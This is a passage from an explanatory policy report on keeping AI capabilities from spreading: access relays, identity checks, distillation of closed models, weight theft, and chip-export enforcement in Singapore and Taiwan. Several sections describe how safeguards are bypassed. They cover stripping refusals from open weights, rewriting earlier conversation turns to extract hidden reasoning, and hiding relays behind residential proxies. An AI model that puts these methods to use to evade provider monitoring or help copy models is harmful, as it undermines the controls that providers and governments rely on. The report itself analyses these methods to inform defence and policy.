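Such a check would make collecting free credits unprofitable if it added more than 70 cents to the cost of an account, because a relay operator selling at 14 cents on the dollar gets only 70 cents for a $5 free credit. No public price exists for a verified Claude account, but Qian cites a black market in iris scans, collected in Cambodia and Kenya for the digital-identity project Worldcoin, where a scan sold for under $30. If a verified account cost $30, the relay would have to sell tokens worth about $210 at list price to recover it. That would end the free-credit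 trade but have little effect on an operator who shares out $200 subscriptions.

Sellers can pass the check by using AI to produce a false document and a moving image of a face, or by paying a real person to take it. Qian reports, from informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit these people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. A criminal may later use the face of someone who was paid a few dollars to open a bank account, leaving her as the person the police can identify.

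Providers also look for relays by their behaviour. An account that is active around the clock, for what seem to be dozens of people with different habits, probably isn't used by just one programmer. Team Cymru gave the affected companies the addresses of the relays it found. But operators can hide behind residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections, and blocking the proxies' addresses would also block the households. Seven of the 26 commercial sponsors of the most popular relay program sell these proxies. Qian says a banned operator can be back in business within hours.

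Many business customers insist that the provider keep no record of what they send, so a shell company with such a contract would be hard to investigate afterwards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced in September 2026 that looks for misuse automatically without storing customer data. It should help against customers who ask for something plainly harmful, but it would be less likely to flag a relay whose users mostly write ordinary code.

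These measures also burden honest users. They hand over identity documents that a hacker might steal, and some lose accounts by mistake, although the companies publish little about how often. In the most drastic example, US government export controls in June 2026 barred every foreign national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. To comply, the company had to switch off both models for all its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Presumably it had no reliable way to tell which customers were American.

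The order also affected the organisations that Anthropic had vetted unevenly. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept an early version of Mythos, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Chinese customers of relays lost these two models like other users, but could still use all the other models.

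Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, concludes that US government efforts to disrupt the relay market will have limited effect. That seems right for relays that serve ordinary programmers, because demand is large and each relay is cheap to replace. Key theft is easier to address. Willison wants providers to let customers set a firm spending cap on each key, which would limit the victim's loss, make the key worth less to a thief, and barely affect honest users.

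### The free alternative

A criminal who only needs a competent model does not have to buy access to a closed one. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. People publish these "uncensored" versions for others to download. Using one requires no account or identity check, and no company can read the requests or ban the user.

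Running one is also cheap. A small model works on a gaming graphics card. A very large one can run on a server with eight H200s, which together have enough memory for a trillion parameters at one byte each and can answer many people at once. The Chinese university that rented H200s in 2026 paid about $1.50 per chip per hour, and at that price the server would cost about $12 an hour.

Free downloadable models limit both what a criminal will pay for a stolen key or a jailbroken chatbot and what identity checks on closed models can prevent. A fraudster who wants convincing emails in good English can write them with a free model, so a provider that closes his account can no longer monitor him but hasn't stopped him. Checks do more good where closed models are clearly ahead, as Mythos was in finding software flaws, and where months may pass before anyone can download something comparable.

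## How can the capability of a closed model be copied?

A relay's customer can use a closed model only until the provider closes the account. A company that saves the model's answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation, and keep that model after losing access to the original. The other way to get a lasting copy is to steal the weights, which is harder but yields the original model.

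### Learning from a model's answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form of the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to fit the abilities of a large model, the teacher, into a smaller and cheaper one, the student. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Ordinary training text contains only "Canberra". The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities because they also show that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Melbourne.

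Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's:

L = α · T² · Σ p(w) · log[p(w) / q(w)] − (1 − α) · log q₁(correct word)

Here p(w) and q(w) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each word w, and the sum is zero when the two agree on every word. The "temperature" T flattens p and q so that unlikely words count for more. At T = 2, the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% become about 69%, 21% and 10%. Flattening also weakens the training signal, and the factor T² makes up for that. The last term is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct word a low probability, where q₁ is the student's unflattened probability, and α sets the balance between this penalty and the sum.

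A company can copy its own model by training another on the full list of probabilities the first gives for each next word. An outsider usually can't, because an API returns words and not the whole list. Some APIs used to return a few of the probabilities as well. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), used these to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. The method did not recover the many layers beneath it, and OpenAI then changed its API.

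The outsider therefore collects prompts and answers, and trains the student to write the same text:

L = −Σ log q(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The loss penalises the student for assigning a low probability to any word wₜ of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the words before it. If the teacher answers the same prompt many times, words appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so this loss pushes the student towards the same probabilities as matching them directly would. This takes more queries, because Melbourne would appear in only about one in fifty answers.

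### What the student learns, and what it doesn't

A model trained on a closed model's answers easily picks up its style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident manner, and they had barely improved on tasks that the answers did not cover.

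Reasoning transfers much better than those early results suggested. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had full access to the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers.

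American companies generally hide their models' reasoning from customers and show a summary instead, partly to prevent copying. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's tests, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries.

A teacher model can also improve a student model without supplying text for it to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data or to grade the student's attempts at a problem. Grading is useful for tasks such as translating a whole program into another language, where no simple check can show whether the result is right. The student learns from its own best attempts, so it isn't limited to copying the teacher's approach.

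The student still needs a good base model that has already learned language and general knowledge from trillions of words. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they had reached Claude through relays.

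| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Why Anthropic named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

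The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily send, so Anthropic had to compare accounts to find the campaigns. It looked for many accounts sending variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It published its conclusions without the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check them. Metadata that points to a particular researcher is good evidence of who sent a request but weaker evidence of what they did with the answer, because testing a rival's product or using Claude to write ordinary code also produces many exchanges. The evidence against MiniMax seems the strongest. Anthropic observed that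 campaign before MiniMax launched the model it was training, and when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the 6.4 billion it is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS argues. The volumes Anthropic detected are large for MiniMax and Moonshot, but much less so for DeepSeek.

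### More accusers, and the Chinese reply

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier. In a letter to the House committee on China, it described activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, without saying who was behind it.

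In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memo that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He also wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

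In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to train its new Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

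Xian's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. The answers could still have played a smaller role, since developers can add fine-tuning data in the last weeks before a launch. The window was also somewhat longer than 15 days, because customers were using Fable 5 before the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says one distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

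The most detailed official account is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the claims against each company. Z.AI allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread requests across them. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

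The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and they list Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models it used. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three came out, so they could have contributed only to later updates of V3 and R1. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That may be true, but most of the American models on the list came out too late to affect the figure.

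The advisory adds that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld notes that the agencies give no direct evidence of state direction, so the claim of awareness is an inference.

China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

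### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

All three descriptions are partly right, because they apply to different parts of what happened. The training method is ordinary. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found companies and universities openly distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the story, says that distillation is not illegal. In one example from 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, used the result to train an Alibaba model, and published the method in a paper.

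OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. But a contract binds only the person who accepted it, who may be a relay operator using a false name. Even if the provider identifies the developer, it would have to collect damages from a company in China.

Theft is the hardest claim to establish. Copyright offers little help because American law protects only works with a human author, as critics of the July accusation against Moonshot pointed out, and because providers' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in a model's answers.

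Trade-secret law is more promising for the American companies. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret, which could cover opening thousands of accounts under false names. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a rival's use of a program to copy millions of quotes from an insurance database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But the statute does not treat reverse engineering as improper, and studying a product's output looks a lot like reverse engineering. No American court appears to have applied the *Compulife* reasoning to a language model's answers.

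How the copier got access to the model may matter more than what it did with the output. Stolen payment cards and API keys are evidence of fraud whether or not distillation is lawful. A university that paid for its own account and published what it did is in a very different position from a company that concealed itself with 20,000 false accounts.

The US and Chinese governments have both kept their positions on distillation flexible. In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official cited by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard and said it was open to acting on real theft, but made no commitment. A bill before Congress would require a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to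 Deterrence* explains. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April. By mid-October, BIS had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. These lawsuits don't excuse the use of fake accounts to copy a model, but they make it awkward for the companies to argue that training on others' text is theft in itself. The companies have mostly objected to the deception and the scale of the copying.

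### The crackdown of autumn 2026

American companies have done more than the courts to limit distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. One change stops users from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

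OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. In its tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers may find attacks that OpenAI's testers did not try. The defence protects only the reasoning, so a customer can still save the final answers and train on those, as the Shanghai researchers did.

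These measures have drawbacks for honest users. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong. The September advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A company running a very large evaluation can look like a distiller, so some legitimate customers may get poor answers without knowing why.

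The first sign that better safeguards against distillation were having an effect in China came on 26 November. The Business Times cited a person familiar with the matter who said the safeguards were one reason for the delay of Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights. Z.AI had planned to release it that month. The same person said the new American rule on renting chips abroad could delay it until 2027.

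Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, a developer without enough answers from American models can still improve its own models in other ways.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. None of the three sources is neutral, and the evidence does not show whether distillation was the main reason.

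CNAS, which thinks the threat is serious, explains that directly measuring how much distillation helps Chinese models is nearly impossible. Someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models do better on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be a result of distillation or of developers caring more about coding.

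Some arithmetic at least shows the scale. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Lambert's upper estimate for all three campaigns together is 400 billion, about a fortieth of that. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, and K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so training a model like K2 on all the copied text would take:

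6 × 32 billion × 400 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²² operations

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do this in a little over two days. The tokens would also be cheap. At $15 per million, Anthropic's usual price for output from its mid-range models in 2025, 400 billion would cost $6 million, or about $840,000 from a relay charging 14% of that price.

The copied text therefore replaces only a small part of the work of making such a model. But it may account for much of the model's skill at coding or using tools, where Chinese developers most needed to catch up. Paying experts to write that much material would cost far more than $6 million.

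Anthropic argues that distillation is a reason to keep the chip controls, because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. The calculation only partly supports this. Training a model on the extracted answers takes few chips, but building a base model that can learn from those answers takes a great many, as does the trial-and-error training that often follows.

The crackdown may eventually give better evidence. If distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress and Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% is right, the gap should start to widen over the next few releases. But BIS restricted offshore chip rental in the same season, so either measure could explain a slowdown. Continued rapid progress would suggest that neither was decisive. Chinese developers can also distil one another's open-weight models, as CNAS notes. They can see every output probability and nobody can close their accounts,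 so skills that one company has already copied will go on spreading.

### Taking the weights themselves

A distiller gets an imitation, and only of the skills it asked about. The weights are the whole model, including abilities the owner has never put on sale. They are also surprisingly easy to move. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. On a line that carries a billion bits a second:

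8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A pocket-sized drive can hold the same file. The owner can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. Transferring the file at 10 million bits a second would take more than nine days, which gives someone time to notice.

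Neither of the two best-known leaks required a break-in. Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies had already spread widely. Within weeks, researchers at Stanford had trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Stanford had legitimate access to LLaMA, but anyone with the leaked weights could do the same. Leaks and distillation therefore reinforce each other, because the leak supplies a base model that an outsider could not afford to train.

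In the second leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called "miqu" to a public website. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. He did not demand its removal but jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company.

The main criminal case concerns secrets about how to build AI systems, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine. He uploaded the pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was involved with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret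 theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to ten. Two thousand pages of text amount to a few megabytes, so a limit on outgoing data would not have caught him.

Two incidents in October 2026 raised fears about model weights, but no one found that any had been taken in either case. In one, on 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

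In the other incident, researchers at a security start-up called Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

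No theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public. This is only modestly reassuring, because a careful thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the owner might not know about the theft.

### How well do laboratories protect weights?

The usual yardstick comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels. Each level should probably stop the attackers in its row of the table, and those in the rows above:

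| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would need help from national-security agencies. One difficulty is that a company can't earn money from a model that is cut off from its customers. A company that serves millions of people keeps copies of its weights in many data centres, often owned by a cloud provider, and all those machines must be able to send answers to the outside world.

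The leading laboratories do not publish independent ratings on this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That roughly matches level 3, though it only partly meets the level's requirement on insiders. No laboratory has publicly shown that it could withstand an attack by a determined state.

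The budgets in the table may also be out of date, because AI has made skilled hacking cheaper. An attack that cost $1 million in 2024 may cost much less now. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a criminal intrusion in which the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion by the same loose group, AI agents did nearly all the work. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, but they have to fix nearly all of them.

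### Why border controls fit copies badly

Auditors could count Megaspeed's chips and see that many were unaccounted for, but after a theft of weights, the owner still has every file and the service runs as before. The only trace may be an entry in a network log. A customs officer can open a crate of servers, but a terabyte of encrypted data looks the same whether or not it contains a stolen model.

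Chip smugglers also take a risk with every shipment, and each one they lose means fewer chips in China, whereas someone stealing a model needs to succeed only once. The stolen copy can then supply every laboratory in a country at almost no cost, so stopping later copies achieves very little. No one can recall a model once it has leaked, as Meta found with LLaMA.

A licence requirement such as the withdrawn rule on weights would do little to prevent copying. Licences restrain exporters who want to stay in business, but thieves would ignore them. Licences are even less suited to distillation, in which the American company itself sends millions of separate answers abroad, each harmless on its own. The useful controls apply before anything crosses the border, through the laboratory's security and its checks on who opens accounts.

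Chip controls still limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. One server is enough to run the model, but a service for millions of people needs thousands of servers, and training a successor needs even more. A state with few chips can therefore use a stolen model for a handful of important tasks, but not to build an AI industry.

Copies also become outdated quickly, so a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again or learn to do the research. MiniMax evidently thought so, since it redirected half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The 2023 LLaMA models are now far weaker than ones that anybody can download legally.

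A stolen model becomes outdated as better ones appear, but this protects the company's commercial lead more than it protects the public. If the stolen model could find serious flaws in software, it still can, and a criminal group needs only one server to run it. The danger falls only as defenders fix the flaws it can find, perhaps with the help of a better model.

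## Why are chip controls hard to enforce, and what has enforcement achieved?

An inspector can find a smuggled server, unlike a copied model, because it is heavy, stays in one building and draws a lot of electricity. But the United States has few inspectors, many of the servers pass through countries where American agents have no police powers, and the companies that sell them earn nothing by looking for them.

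### A small agency

BIS has $122 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and 299 enforcement positions, the agency's head told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). He said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. They also police much more than AI chips, including chipmaking machines and design software.

A single shipment of high-end chips can cost more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year, according to Caleb Withers of CNAS, quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. BIS had $87 million for enforcement that fiscal year, according to its enforcement chief's testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026).

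BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes one officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia, the region through which most known smuggling routes run.

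If each of the 25 did one end-use check a week, they would complete about 1,250 a year across all controlled products and countries. Megaspeed alone imported enough chips to fill 17,000 servers. The checks also depend on goodwill. Singapore's government describes the June 2025 check at Megaspeed as voluntary.

For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Money may not be the only constraint, since the GAO, Congress's auditing office, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

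### What the government has to prove

A company that ships a controlled chip directly to China without a licence can owe a civil fine even if it made an honest mistake. A seller is liable for a customer's diversion if it had "knowledge" that the diversion would happen. Under BIS's rules, that includes being aware of a high probability that it will.

The "knowledge" standard works better for a single suspicious order than for a steady flow of slightly doubtful ones. Suppose a server builder thinks each of a hundred orders has a 10% chance of ending up in China. It should expect about ten diversions, but it isn't aware of a high probability of diversion in any one sale. Unless there are specific warning signs, it can fill all hundred orders without having "knowledge" about any of them.

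To send someone to prison, prosecutors also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the rules wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The best evidence is usually what people wrote to each other. In the case of the $170 million order from supposed Thai buyers, Gerut quotes a message in which one defendant allegedly told another to delete every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. He allegedly added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Few defendants leave such explicit evidence, and a smuggler who gives instructions only by phone is much harder to convict.

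The five-year limitation period also makes enforcement harder. Most of these investigations take years, and from October 2027 the government will start to lose the ability to bring cases over the earliest shipments that broke the October 2022 controls. Peters has publicly supported extending the period to ten years, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*.

### The seller's incentives

Server builders and resellers earn as much revenue from a server that is diverted as from one that isn't, and American law does not make them guarantee where it will be a year after the sale. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that the trade exists because "the money is just too good."

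Nvidia previously called reports of smuggling "tall tales" and said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. The company now says its own checks have led to prosecutions. That claim seems fair for the Thai order, which Nvidia and Super Micro both reported.

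### Why Singapore prosecutes chip cases as fraud

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Sending an H100 to China against American rules is not in itself an offence in Singapore, but lying to a supplier is. Section 424B of the penal code punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the main American export-control charge.

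The investigation began with an anonymous tip, which Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said did not come from any government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. By then they were investigating 22 people and companies (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). The servers in the case were worth more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

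The case centres on the Aperia Group, three related companies that bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025, its managers told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Separately, Li Ming allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. He also allegedly said he was only an employee of the company, which police say he controlled.

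In July 2026, prosecutors filed more charges and charged companies for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes those charges, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) covers a fifth defendant, charged in November.

| Accused | Position at the time | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
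| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, operating chief of NJ Global Financial | 41, over servers said to be proceeds of fraud |
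| Aperia companies (three) | Buyers of the servers | 8 of fraud in total |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of the servers | 2 of fraud |

Prosecutors have also charged Shi's two companies, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. None has been convicted. Wei's lawyers said that he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, reports that Wei has pleaded not guilty.

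The fraud charge spares prosecutors from having to prove that the servers reached China, or even that they contained restricted chips, because the alleged crime was complete once Aperia deceived its supplier. They do have to prove that Aperia was not going to be the end user. They might do so with sales records, since Shi's companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to the charges against him. The Singapore police should be able to obtain those records.

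The November charges also extend the case to a buyer. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud. If a court accepts that, anyone who knowingly buys a fraudulently obtained server in Singapore risks up to ten years in prison for each purchase, regardless of the chips' status under American law.

Money laundering law also lets the police pursue the profits. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million (US$29 million) from the scheme towards a house worth S$55 million, and the police have barred him from selling it.

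### Evidence that stayed abroad

The Megaspeed inquiry shows a limit of the fraud approach. Singapore opened it in February 2025, unaware that the US Commerce Department had been investigating the same company since 2024. It learned of the US interest from the end-use check on 24 June 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The two friendly governments therefore investigated the company for about four months without sharing information.

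The police impounded the passport of Alice Huang, who was then Megaspeed's chief executive. But the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. The police needed records from the servers' origin and destination to prove that a declaration about where they were going was false. The ministry says that Super Micro cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the US authorities provided little help despite repeated requests since July 2025.

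In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left the same day. Three weeks later, prosecutors in New York unsealed the Super Micro indictment. In April Shanmugam told parliament that the United States had not approached Singapore to share information about any Singaporean involvement in the case (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

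This is Singapore's account, and American prosecutors often have good reasons to withhold evidence from foreign police while a suspect is at large. But Huang was in Singapore without a passport for eight months, and no American charge or extradition request had become public by the time she left.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed itself and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The department had begun investigating the company about two years earlier. On 24 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two countries were working on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on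 chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). A permanent arrangement for sharing sales records would probably have helped more in this case than another law.

### Taiwan and Malaysia

Taiwanese prosecutors face a similar problem. Breaking US chip controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so in August 2026 they brought a case using breach of trust and other charges, according to *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026). Breach of trust treats the employer as the victim, much as fraud charges in Singapore treat the supplier as the victim.

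Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro, over alleged illegal exports to China of servers with B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers allegedly reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four of the accused, including the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips.

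This case is relevant to proposals that sellers do more checks, because mandatory customer visits do little good if the visitor is in on the scheme. According to the prosecutors, staff already had to visit any customer who bought more than eight high-end AI servers. Mills says the defendants staged a fake data-centre audit to get round the controls. Super Micro says the arrests resulted from its own cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities, but Singapore's experience of the company was rather different.

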